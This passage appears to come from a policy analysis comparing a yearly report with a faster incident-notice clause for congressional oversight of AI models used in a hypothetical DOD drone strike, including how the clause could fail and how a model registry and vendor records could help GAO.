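Under the yearly report, legislators would wait 194 days after the strike and might still not learn of it. If the report came six months late, it would arrive at the end of the following June. On this year's calendar, that would be after the House committee had approved the next defense bill.

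The clause would give them the first notice five days after the strike. The House passed its bill on July 22 this year, so a member on a similar schedule would have almost four weeks to write an amendment. More importantly, a staffer who read the February notice could have asked about dust four months before anyone died. The May update would have given a reason to ask again, though the clause doesn't require anyone to read either document.

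The clause could also fail inside DOD. If investigators blamed the drone crew and nobody suspected the model, DOD would owe no incident notice. If the unit described its work as testing, DOD might never have sent the first notice either. The funding cutoff wouldn't help, since Congress wouldn't know a document was missing.

An independent record of who uses which model would make such omissions easier to find. The House draft would require DOD to keep a registry of the AI on its shared platforms, with each system's version history and performance, and GAO could compare it with the notices. The registry wouldn't cover models that individual programs had bought. For those, GAO would need the vendors' billing and usage records, which could show that a targeting unit was running a model DOD had never reported.
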